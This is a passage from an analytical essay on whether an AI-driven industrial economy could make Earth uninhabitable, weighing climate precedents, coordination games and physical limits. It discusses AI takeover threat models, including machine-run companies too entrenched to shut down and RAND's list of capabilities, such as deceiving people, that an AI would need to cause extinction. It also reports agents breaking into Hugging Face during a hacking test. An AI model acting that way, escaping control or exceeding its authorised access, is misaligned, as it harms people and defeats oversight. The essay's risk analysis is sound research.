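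The improvement is only in projected warming, and some of it comes from changes in how analysts calculate it. The UN's current-policy figure dropped from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* attributes 0.1°C of that drop to new methods. The projection based on pledges then rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026, because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, points out that emissions are now above all the main baseline scenarios that climate modellers have drawn up for their next round of work, including the one labelled "High".

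Slowing the damage also doesn't undo it. To bring warming back down to 1.5°C by 2100, people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. Removal methods other than tree planting and similar measures currently offset less than half an hour's worth of each year's fossil emissions. If an AI economy did cumulative damage like this, people would have to stop it well before the total became intolerable, because they might not be able to reverse it afterwards.

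### The ozone layer

Countries have dealt much more successfully with another global pollutant, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals were useful in refrigerators and spray cans, and nobody released them in order to damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs and similar substances, and nearly every country has joined. Barrett notes in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) that, because CFCs are also greenhouse gases, the Montreal Protocol has done more to limit climate change than the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, aspired to do.

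Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because countries had little to gain from cooperating. The benefits of banning CFCs were so large, and the costs so low, that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. Rich countries were like a country that pays 2 for a cut worth 3 to itself, so the treaty added little to what they would have done anyway.

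Poorer countries still had less reason to give up CFCs, and factories might have moved to whichever countries stayed out. The Montreal Protocol therefore used payments to help bring in poorer countries and restricted trade between members and non-members. Staying out meant losing access to a market that included most of the world's rich economies. The Kyoto Protocol borrowed several features from Montreal but did not penalize countries that stayed out.

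The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club", whose members would impose sanctions on countries that don't join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work for the climate might be neither credible nor legitimate. Countries use fossil fuels to make almost everything, whereas CFCs were a small group of chemicals with substitutes. Barrett instead proposes breaking the problem into separate agreements, for example on individual gases.

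The ozone case shows that people don't always fail at problems of this kind. But ozone depletion was an easier problem than fossil fuel use in most of the ways that matter, so solving it gives little assurance about a harder one. To use either case as a guide to AI, we would need to know how much AI companies would lose by switching to less harmful methods, and whether anyone could penalise those that refused. Governments could use trade sanctions against companies that still depend on human customers and suppliers, but by the end of the production web story the companies supply all of one another's needs, so sanctions would no longer work.

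### The narrowest claim

The record supports most of the first premise in the argument from climate change to extinction, but researchers still dispute whether the harm arose because actors "did not coordinate", as the premise suggests. The premise would be safer if it said only that serious shared harm can build up for decades without anyone intending it, even when it is widely known, and that people can partly correct it.

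The safer version is compatible with free-riding, domestic conflict and some actors profiting from the damage. It applies only to harm as serious as people have so far seen or expected from climate change. Few governments in this record believed they were choosing between cutting emissions and everyone dying, and governments might have acted differently if they had.

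## Would actors also fail to coordinate if the harm were extinction?

A common objection to the climate precedent is that people will put up with a warmer planet but not with dying. In *People will try to make ASI*, an online dialogue about artificial superintelligence, the character Bob expects small AI catastrophes to come before large ones, and argues that "no one wants to die so we'll coordinate" once the small ones happen. Alice replies that people have handled nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and climate change badly. She also expects people to treat each sign of danger as a reason to build AI faster, before a rival does.

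Bob's argument is about incentives, so we can check it by adding a catastrophe to the free-rider model.

### How a larger loss changes the incentives

In Barrett's two-country example, a cut in emissions costs the country that makes it 4 and is worth 3 to each country. Now suppose that a catastrophe will also cost each country 100 unless both cut:

| | B cuts | B emits |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −101, B gets −97 |
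| **A emits** | A gets −97, B gets −101 | A gets −100, B gets −100 |

If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and −97 by emitting, so A's best reply is to cut. This would be true for any loss above 1, not just 100, because A gains only 1 by emitting while B cuts. But if B emits, the catastrophe happens anyway, and cutting leaves A slightly worse off. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both cut and one where both emit.

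Game theorists call this a coordination game. Neither country has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other, so cooperation is easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, but still harder than it was for the ban on CFCs, which every industrial country wanted regardless of what the others did.

How much A needs to trust B depends on the size of the loss. A loses 1 on balance by cutting (it gives up 4 and gets 3 back) but avoids a loss of 100 if B cuts too, so A should cut if it sees more than a 1 in 100 chance that B will. If the loss from the catastrophe were only 2, A would need to see more than a 1 in 2 chance. So Bob is right that higher stakes make cooperation easier.

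Coordination gets harder with more countries. Suppose there are ten, and all of them have to cut emissions to avoid the catastrophe. If A thinks each of the other nine is as likely as not to cut, independently, the chance that they all will is 1 in 512. A should then emit, even with a loss of 100 at stake. If only seven of the ten have to cut, the outcome where exactly seven do is stable, because any of the seven would bring on the catastrophe by leaving. The other three can emit safely, so the ten may spend a long time arguing over which three get to do so.

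### Experiments with a shared loss

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2008. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment, six players received €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

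Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90 per cent, only about half of them reached it.

The failures at lower risk are not very surprising. An equal share of the target is €20, so a player who pays it in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps €40 if the group is lucky, which is worth €36 on average at a 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. Players who cared only about money therefore did better by ignoring the target at 10 per cent, and gained nothing by reaching it at 50 per cent. Only the 90 per cent version tests Bob's argument. Players there could expect five times as much money if they all paid their share as if nobody contributed, and about half the groups still failed.

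One reason is that a contribution is wasted if the group falls short. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) list several ways to deal with this: a player can give early to signal willingness, give a fair share every round, or wait and make up whatever is missing. Waiting is dangerous when everyone does it, because if nobody gives anything for five rounds, all six players must give the maximum in each of the last five to reach €120.

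In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and how they expected the game to go. Committed free riders didn't change their behavior, but cooperative players were less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew they needed exactly €120, but people trying to prevent a real catastrophe rarely have such an exact target. Nobody knows, for example, how much farmland or clean water an AI economy could take before the losses became fatal. Starting in 2012, Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments comparing a known danger threshold with an uncertain one.

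*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes the research that followed. Groups that know where the threshold is can coordinate to stay on the safe side of it. When the threshold is uncertain, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost guaranteed, though players still cooperate more than they do when there is no threshold.

In a simplified example with 100 actors, restraint lowers each actor's payoff by 1 and a catastrophe lowers it by 20. If everyone knows that 60 must hold back to prevent the catastrophe, then 60 holding back is stable, because any one of them who stopped would gain 1 and lose 20. If the number needed is instead equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, each actor's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 0.2 to the actor, less than the 1 it gives up. The uncertainty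 therefore turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which all 100 would be better off if everyone held back, but each prefers not to.

Better science could help by narrowing the range. If the actors learned that the number needed was between 51 and 60, then once 50 of them held back, each additional actor who did so would lower the risk by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 2, which is more than an actor gives up by holding back.

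A larger loss could help too. If each actor stood to lose 1,000 instead of 20, restraint would be worth 10 to each of them even with the full range of uncertainty. But a threat of extinction wouldn't necessarily overcome doubt about the threshold, because the loss that matters here is the decision-maker's own. A company can't lose more than everything it has, and a selfish executive who expects to die in a lesser disaster loses nothing extra if everyone else dies too. People who care about their children or about humanity have more at stake, and how far that concern would affect decisions depends partly on who runs the companies and governments.

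### What the games leave out

The players in these experiments are usually students, and they risk money that the experimenters have just given them. Someone who gambles with €20 might be much more careful with their life, so the games may make people look more reckless than they would be when facing extinction.

Other differences make coordination easier in the games than in the real world. The experimenters told players the odds, and players had little reason to doubt them, whereas people argue about whether AI is dangerous at all. Each player also decided alone and bore the loss personally, but a chief executive has to satisfy investors, and a government has to deal with industries that profit from the damage. And no player could win a fortune by holding out while the others paid.

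Experimenters cannot threaten players with death, so it is hard to weigh these differences against one another. The results are better evidence of what helps or hinders cooperation, such as a known threshold, than of how often people would cooperate to stay alive.

### AI agents sharing a resource

In the production web story, software makes most of the companies' decisions, so the question is partly whether AI systems can coordinate. Researchers began to test this with GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents live off a common resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents, all running on the same language model, that negotiate and decide how much to harvest. Each agent's goals are to harvest a lot and to survive, but the resource runs out if together they take too much.

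In the original study, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), only the largest and most powerful models ever managed the resource sustainably, and the best of these had a survival rate below 54 per cent. Communication between agents was key to success, as it was for people.

The reproduction study suggests that agents may fail because they can't predict the long-term effects of what they take, so selfishness may not have been the main problem. The study's remedy is an extra instruction that in effect tells agents where the threshold is, by giving them the largest sustainable harvest and warning that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more.

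The 2024 scores are weak evidence about current models, which are far better at planning. Researchers have since studied institutions among AI agents, including elected leaders, sanctions and reputation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents in a GovSim commons can govern themselves when the commons is failing.

An accident in the summer of 2026 suggests that newer agents can cooperate closely. During a test of their hacking skills, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another technology company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. But these agents were not sharing a scarce resource, and they all came from one company and were taking the same test.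 Agents working for rival firms would have less reason to help one another. If they did cooperate, they might protect their firms' production rather than the air humans breathe.

### What AI developers have done

AI developers also provide evidence, and they face much higher stakes than players in a laboratory game. Some of their staff say the technology could kill everyone. Although the developers are trying to coordinate the pace of AI research rather than industrial pollution, they are competitors who see a shared danger and have strong reasons to carry on.

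On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A few days later the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories want a way to slow down in case it becomes necessary, but the letter commits nobody to slowing down now (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's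 dilemma.

In September Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

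The two most important governments, those of the US and China, were unenthusiastic. President Donald Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that 20 countries called at the UN for stronger oversight, including a possible international institution to verify compliance, and that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI the same day.

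But a week later, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. It calls for internal safety controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. At the signing, Trump said "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

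The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries that signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems, to report serious incidents and to set up ways to shut systems down. But Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación* points out that the text contains no sanctions or binding deadlines and gives no international body the power to order a shutdown.

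Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken without waiting for it. The company delayed training its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* links the difference to pressure from investors. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

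### Are the stakes changing behaviour?

This record can be read hopefully. Oil companies have spent decades interfering with regulation, but the heads of competing AI companies asked for it within months of seeing their systems misbehave. Anthropic delayed a valuable product with no promise that others would do the same, and OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face attack. Even the US and Chinese governments have cooperated a little. Amodei's second essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

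Competition may also be continuing much as before. The companies have accepted delays of weeks, and every commitment so far is voluntary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself, even if its example also makes them more careful. He adds that companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised. A company can also have selfish reasons for restraint. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, so the help with hiring offsets some of the disadvantage of such practices.

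The public statements fit either reading. In a coordination game, each player wants everyone to hold back, so it has good reason to sign a letter saying so. The same is true in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each player would still cheat once the others complied. We could tell which game the companies are in by watching what they do when they can see that their rivals have slowed down, but so far none of them has been in that position.

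Beliefs about the danger may matter more than its actual size. Suppose two rivals agree that an AI catastrophe would cost each of them 100, and that it might happen if either of them races ahead. If it doesn't happen, one that raced alone gains 30 and the one that slowed down loses 30. With these invented numbers, rival A can expect the following on average:

| | Chance of catastrophe 20% | Chance of catastrophe 50% |
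|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | −35 |
| A slows down, B races | −44 | −65 |
| Both race | −20 | −50 |

If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, A wants to slow down as long as B does. If it is 20 per cent, A does better by racing whatever B does. A's preference changes at about 23 per cent. If A believes the chance is 50 per cent and B believes it is 20, B will race. A will then race too, because racing gives it −50 and slowing down alone gives it −65. A single powerful sceptic, such as a president who calls the danger a hoax, could therefore be enough to keep companies and countries racing even if they take the danger seriously.

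People might agree more easily about damage from an AI economy than about the risk of a future superintelligence, because they could measure the loss of farmland and oxygen as it happened, well before food ran out. In the production web story, though, the companies are already too well defended to stop by the time people are certain of the danger, so sceptics would have to accept the evidence while governments could still shut the factories down.

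## Could industry physically make the Earth uninhabitable?

Even if nobody shuts the factories down, physical limits might keep the damage short of extinction. For example, fuel can run out, or harm can grow more slowly than pollution does. These limits are a large part of why few researchers expect climate change to kill everyone. But some of them are specific to fossil fuels, and an AI economy might run on another energy source.

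### How dangerous is climate change itself?

*Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) found no comprehensive scientific assessment of whether environmental damage could end humanity, so the best-known judgements come from popular books. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000. His definition covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if some people survive, so the implied chance of extinction is no higher. The writer David Wallace-Wells guessed that humans would survive any foreseeable warming. Mark Lynas, who has written several books on climate science, concluded that warming of 5 or 6°C or more could lead to extinction.

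Kemp considers Ord's estimate largely baseless, because even the best forecasters are rarely accurate more than a year ahead. Kemp also objects that Ord answered the easier question of whether the whole Earth would become uninhabitable, when people could die out even if parts of it stayed habitable. That is a good objection to the estimate, but Ord's reasoning about habitability is still useful, because physical limits concern only that question.

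McLaughlin (2024) reports in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* that Ord argued people in some regions could grow crops and survive without air conditioning even after 13°C of warming. The philosopher William MacAskill argued similarly about 7 to 10°C and added that temperate regions would come through "relatively unscathed". McLaughlin doubts this and cites climate scientists who consider MacAskill's claims seriously misguided. However, temperate regions could suffer terribly and still be habitable. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes, *Extinction of the human species*, concludes that environmental damage could make civilisation much less resilient but that a direct link to full extinction appears implausible.

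### What limits the warming

Fossil fuel is finite. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses International Energy Agency figures to estimate that about 639,000 exajoules of coal, oil and gas remain, nine-tenths of it coal. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and the world uses about 633 a year.) Burning it all would release roughly 59 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, over 1,300 times this year's emissions. If a little more than half of that stayed in the air, the concentration would rise from 428 parts per million to about 4,600.

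Warming grows much more slowly than the concentration, because each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount. If *C* is the concentration, *C*₀ is the preindustrial concentration and *s* is the warming per doubling, then

warming = *s* × log₂(*C* / *C*₀).

The IPCC's likely range for *s*, the warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide, is 2.5 to 4°C. A rise from the preindustrial 278 parts per million to 4,600 is about four doublings, so it would warm the planet by 10 to 16°C. Even if all the emitted carbon dioxide stayed in the air, the concentration would rise by just under five doublings.

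That ceiling is not very reassuring, since it allows for the 13°C of warming that Ord considered. In practice, cost should stop people well before they reach it, because the total includes a great deal of coal that nobody can mine at a profit today, and solar power keeps getting cheaper.

The more extreme possibility is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming evaporates the oceans and the water vapour traps still more heat. Kemp reports that a 2009 IPCC meeting concluded that human activity had virtually no chance of causing one, though Kemp is unsure whether newer models support this. In a milder version, the moist greenhouse, the planet gradually loses its water to space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the threshold for this at an average surface temperature of about 57°C, give or take 10°C, which is about 42°C above today's average. At 4°C of warming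 per doubling of carbon dioxide, a rise that large would take more than ten doublings, and carbon dioxide would then make up about 40 per cent of the air.

This calculation assumes that every doubling has the same effect, which may be wrong. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a model in which a common type of low cloud breaks up at around 1,300 parts per million, adding another 8°C of warming. The model is very uncertain, but burning all the fuel would take the concentration well past 1,300. Warming could then exceed 20°C, far more than Ord's argument covers.

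Even so, the coast of Antarctica, which now averages roughly −10°C, might have bearable temperatures after warming that made the tropics deadly, although it has hardly any soil. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 12°C of warming would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals because of heat stress, and models in which a rapid rise of only 6°C causes a global collapse of biodiversity. Either would be a catastrophe beyond anything people have experienced, but making large parts of the Earth uninhabitable would still leave some places for survivors to go.

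### Are the worst outcomes under-studied?

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the possibility that climate change could cause societal collapse or human extinction. A later chapter by Kemp gives some evidence for this. Over 60 per cent of the IPCC authors who responded to a survey by the journal *Nature* expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, but fewer than 10 per cent of the mentions of temperature rise in the IPCC's reports concern warming that large.

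Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study such outcomes but think these outcomes already get a lot of attention in science and public debate. Their example is a very high emissions scenario that appears throughout the climate literature. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues maintain that the risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

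Both sides could be right, because scientists may run many simulations of a very hot world without anyone working out how people in it would die. Kemp notes that papers describing 5 or 6°C of warming as catastrophic never explain how that warming would cause mass death.

Kemp and McLaughlin both expect climate change to be dangerous mainly in indirect ways, for instance by helping to start a war or spread disease. In Kemp's example, set in 2075 after 4°C of warming, NATO sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out and stops the spraying. Once the smoke from the war clears, decades of suppressed warming arrive quickly. A modified smallpox virus has also escaped from a laboratory. The last human, a woman living near Dunedin in New Zealand, dies of disease and malnutrition.

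New Zealand is still habitable at the end of this story, which shows how people could go extinct without the Earth reaching any of the physical limits. But most of the deaths depend on a war and an engineered virus, and Kemp offers the story as speculation. Kemp concludes that we don't know whether environmental damage could cause extinction, so low published estimates don't rule it out. An AI economy could also add to other dangers that the physical limits don't cover.

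### Stronger greenhouse gases

Carbon dioxide is a fairly weak greenhouse gas, and industry can make much stronger ones. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, considers whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer, who led the project, wrote in Scientific American that enough of the stronger gases could leave humans with nowhere on Earth to live. Industry could therefore heat the planet beyond the limit on warming from fossil fuels.

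The RAND team concluded that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. One reason is that heating the planet enough to cause extinction would require someone to hide it from human observers.

By the end of the production web story, the companies would have no need for secrecy, because nobody can stop them. The RAND team lists four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without them. The production web controls key physical systems and can run without people, but its companies don't have the goal of causing extinction. RAND's conclusion is therefore better evidence about an AI that attacks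 humanity than about an economy that kills people as a by-product. Even a hostile AI might have an easier task than the report supposes if it had already taken control, because it could use any method and take as long as it liked.

Industry has already released strong greenhouse gases (CFCs) by accident. But for such gases to cause human extinction as a side effect, an AI economy would need some profitable activity that released them on an enormous scale. Critch's stories don't include one, and without it, a release that large seems more likely to be a deliberate attack than a side effect.

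### Running out of oxygen

In the production web story, people die partly because atmospheric oxygen dwindles. We estimate that burning all the fossil fuel in Nachtrieb and Smith's total would use up about 4 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. These fuels release about 13.5 million joules for every kilogram of oxygen they consume, so releasing the full 639,000 exajoules would consume about 47 trillion tonnes of oxygen, out of roughly 1,200 trillion tonnes in the atmosphere.

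For someone at sea level, that would be like moving to a hill 350 metres high. People live permanently in La Paz, Bolivia, at about 3,600 metres, where each breath contains over a third less oxygen than at sea level.

Killing all the plants wouldn't remove much more oxygen in the short run. If everything on land died and rotted, along with the organic matter in soils, the decay would use up around another 1 per cent. The carbon dioxide would be a much bigger problem. Besides causing warming, it would reach 4,600 parts per million in outdoor air, close to the usual workplace limit of 5,000.

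An economy could in principle consume oxygen without burning fuel, for example by letting vast amounts of metal rust. But the main ores of iron and aluminium are already oxides, so refining them into metal and letting it rust again would use little oxygen overall. Of the shortages in Critch's story, the oxygen shortage is the hardest to take literally.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A computer turns its electricity into heat, and a car heats the air, the road and its brakes. Switching to clean power or capturing carbon doesn't remove this heat.

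Waste heat currently has little effect on the global climate. Balbi and Lingam put world energy use at about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases from human activity add about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre. Energy use would have to grow a hundredfold, to 2,000 terawatts, for waste heat to match that, which would take 156 years at 3 per cent annual growth or 18 years at 30 per cent.

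To estimate the warming, Balbi and Lingam balance the energy reaching the surface against the heat it gives off. A hotter planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, *S* is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), *A* is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3) and *T*₀ is the original temperature in kelvin (288), then

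warming = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*)*S*))^¼ − 1].

For 4 watts per square metre, the formula gives only 1.2°C of warming, less than half the low end of the IPCC's range for doubled carbon dioxide. The formula keeps the atmosphere fixed, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam accept that their method probably underestimates the warming. When they checked it against detailed simulations of industrial regions, it gave 0.36°C, compared with 0.44 to 0.54°C in the simulations.

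Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water if the world's energy use rose to about 22,000 times today's level. If it grew by 15 per cent a year, which they estimate is how fast AI's electricity use has grown recently, it would reach that level in 67 years. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.

But the 67-year estimate assumes that all the world's energy use grows as fast as AI's. By Nachtrieb and Smith's own figures, AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. If AI alone grew at 15 per cent, it would need about 40 years just to match the world's present energy use, so boiling would be over a century away. They also list things that could slow the growth, including expensive power and more efficient chips. In their simulation, energy use keeps growing until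 about 2200, when fuel for nuclear fusion runs out, but by their own calculation waste heat would have boiled the oceans decades before that.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, predict that the global ecosystem will collapse much sooner, in about 6.5 years. They estimate that the planet can absorb another 142,000 exajoules before it reaches 1.5°C of warming, then divide this by the 21,900 exajoules it gains each year. They call the yearly gain waste heat, but most of it is heat from sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases. The world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year, would take over 220 years to supply 142,000 exajoules, even if none of it escaped into space. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's direct heat is currently minor. They also treat 1.5°C as the point where ecosystems collapse, which is far more drastic than the usual view that risks rise beyond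 it.

### Which energy sources add heat?

Burning coal or splitting atoms releases energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up, so all of it is extra heat. Sunlight was going to warm the planet anyway. A solar panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat later and somewhere else. Panels still warm the planet a little if they are darker than the ground they cover and so reflect less sunlight. The main energy sources compare as follows:

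| Source | Extra heat | Land needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil and gas | All the energy released, plus much more from greenhouse gases | Little |
| Nuclear fission and fusion | All the energy released | Little |
| Solar panels on the ground | Only from darkening the surface | A lot |
| Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power | None directly | Varies, and crops can grow between wind turbines |
| Solar power beamed down from space | All the energy that reaches the Earth | Little, apart from receivers |

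A nuclear-powered AI economy could therefore grow until heat became the problem, while a solar-powered one would run short of land first. Fusion would make a nuclear-powered economy much easier to build because, by Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate, the fusion fuel in seawater holds over twenty million times as much energy as all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. But nobody runs a commercial fusion plant yet, whereas solar farms are already spreading quickly.

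### Running out of land

The world's cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres. Solar farms covering all of it would supply about 320 terawatts, 16 times present energy use, if they produced an average of 20 watts per square metre. That output is optimistic for today's farms but reasonable for better ones in sunny places. Grazing land is about twice as large, so covering both would supply about 960 terawatts, or 48 times present use.

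The table shows how long energy use would take to reach these levels. The last row assumes that heat from energy use warms the planet as much as an equal amount of heat trapped by greenhouse gases, and that doubling carbon dioxide warms it by 3°C.

| What the energy use would mean | Multiple of today's use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms on all cropland | 16 | 94 | 20 | 11 |
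| Solar farms on all cropland and grazing land | 48 | 131 | 28 | 15 |
| Waste heat equal to doubled carbon dioxide | 100 | 156 | 33 | 18 |
| Waste heat equal to four doublings, about 12°C | 400 | 203 | 43 | 23 |

The first two rows apply to an economy that runs on solar farms, and the last two to one that runs on nuclear power. Solar farms could displace all the world's food production at a level of energy use well below the level that would make a nuclear-powered economy dangerously hot. If the farms produced only 10 watts per square metre, the land would run out even sooner, at 8 and 24 times present energy use.

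The solar farms would also cause some warming. By Balbi and Lingam's method, completely black panels on all the cropland would add at most 3.2 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth. This is slightly more than greenhouse gases add now. Real panels would add much less, because clouds reflect a lot of sunlight before it reaches the ground.

Companies wouldn't have to start with farmland. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, so at the same yield it could supply nine times the world's present energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith also point to companies that plan to put data centres in orbit, where they would use neither land nor the Earth's capacity to lose heat. Cost would determine which places machines used up first. Flat farmland near roads and power lines is cheap to build on, so machines might outbid farmers for it early, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

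Still, covering most of the world's fields would not kill everyone. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Vermeer estimates that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. At today's average, 5,000 people would need 10 square kilometres, less than a millionth of all cropland. Others might live by fishing or grow food under lamps. To cause extinction this way, machines would have to take or poison almost every usable patch of land, along with most other sources of food.

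Fast growth would leave little time between the early losses of farmland and the last ones. At 30 per cent a year, an economy that had covered half of all farmland would need the other half in under three years. At 3 per cent, that would take 23 years, giving people much longer to move, store food or fight back.

Pollution could make land useless for growing food even where industry doesn't cover it. This damage is harder to estimate because it depends on which chemicals an AI economy released and how far they spread. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions chemicals linked to falling fertility as a subject for more research, but says it is premature to treat them as an extinction threat.

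We can infer little about an AI economy from the physical limits on global warming. The supply of fossil carbon doesn't restrict an economy that runs on sunlight or fusion, and the logarithmic relationship between carbon dioxide and warming doesn't apply to waste heat or land use. Such an economy would probably first threaten people's survival by taking land, and habitat loss is a closer precedent for that than climate change. Farmers usually clear forests because they want the soil, not to harm the animals, but some forest species have died out as a result.

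## Does it matter whether the polluters need a habitable planet?

A farmer who clears a forest doesn't need the animals that live there, so the farm does no worse when the last of them dies. An oil company, by contrast, needs people to work on its rigs and buy its petrol, and those people need food, water and bearable temperatures. The company therefore depends on the conditions that its own emissions damage. This dependence limits how far climate change can go, but it might not limit the damage an AI economy does.

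### How dependence limits damage

If warming ruined harvests across much of the world, food prices would rise and people would have less to spend on everything else. Many would fall ill or die. Factories would lose workers and customers, so they would make less and burn less fuel. Emissions would then fall even if no government had passed a law to cut them. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2020, when Covid-19 kept people at home and global fossil emissions fell by about 5 per cent.

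Severe damage also gives people a reason to stop it deliberately, because voters, soldiers and oil company owners all need to feed themselves and their families. Free-riding can defeat this response, but it can't prevent the automatic fall in output, since a factory that loses its workers produces less even if there is no treaty.

The automatic fall in emissions has two weaknesses as a safeguard. Lower emissions would slow the damage without undoing it. And companies need only workers and paying customers, so they could ruin the lives of a great many poor people while losing little themselves. But an economy that needs hundreds of millions of people can't keep polluting at full scale once only a few million are left, so its dependence on people protects much better against extinction than against mass death.

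### Removing dependence by degrees

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

output = *K*^(1−*a*) × *L*^*a*,

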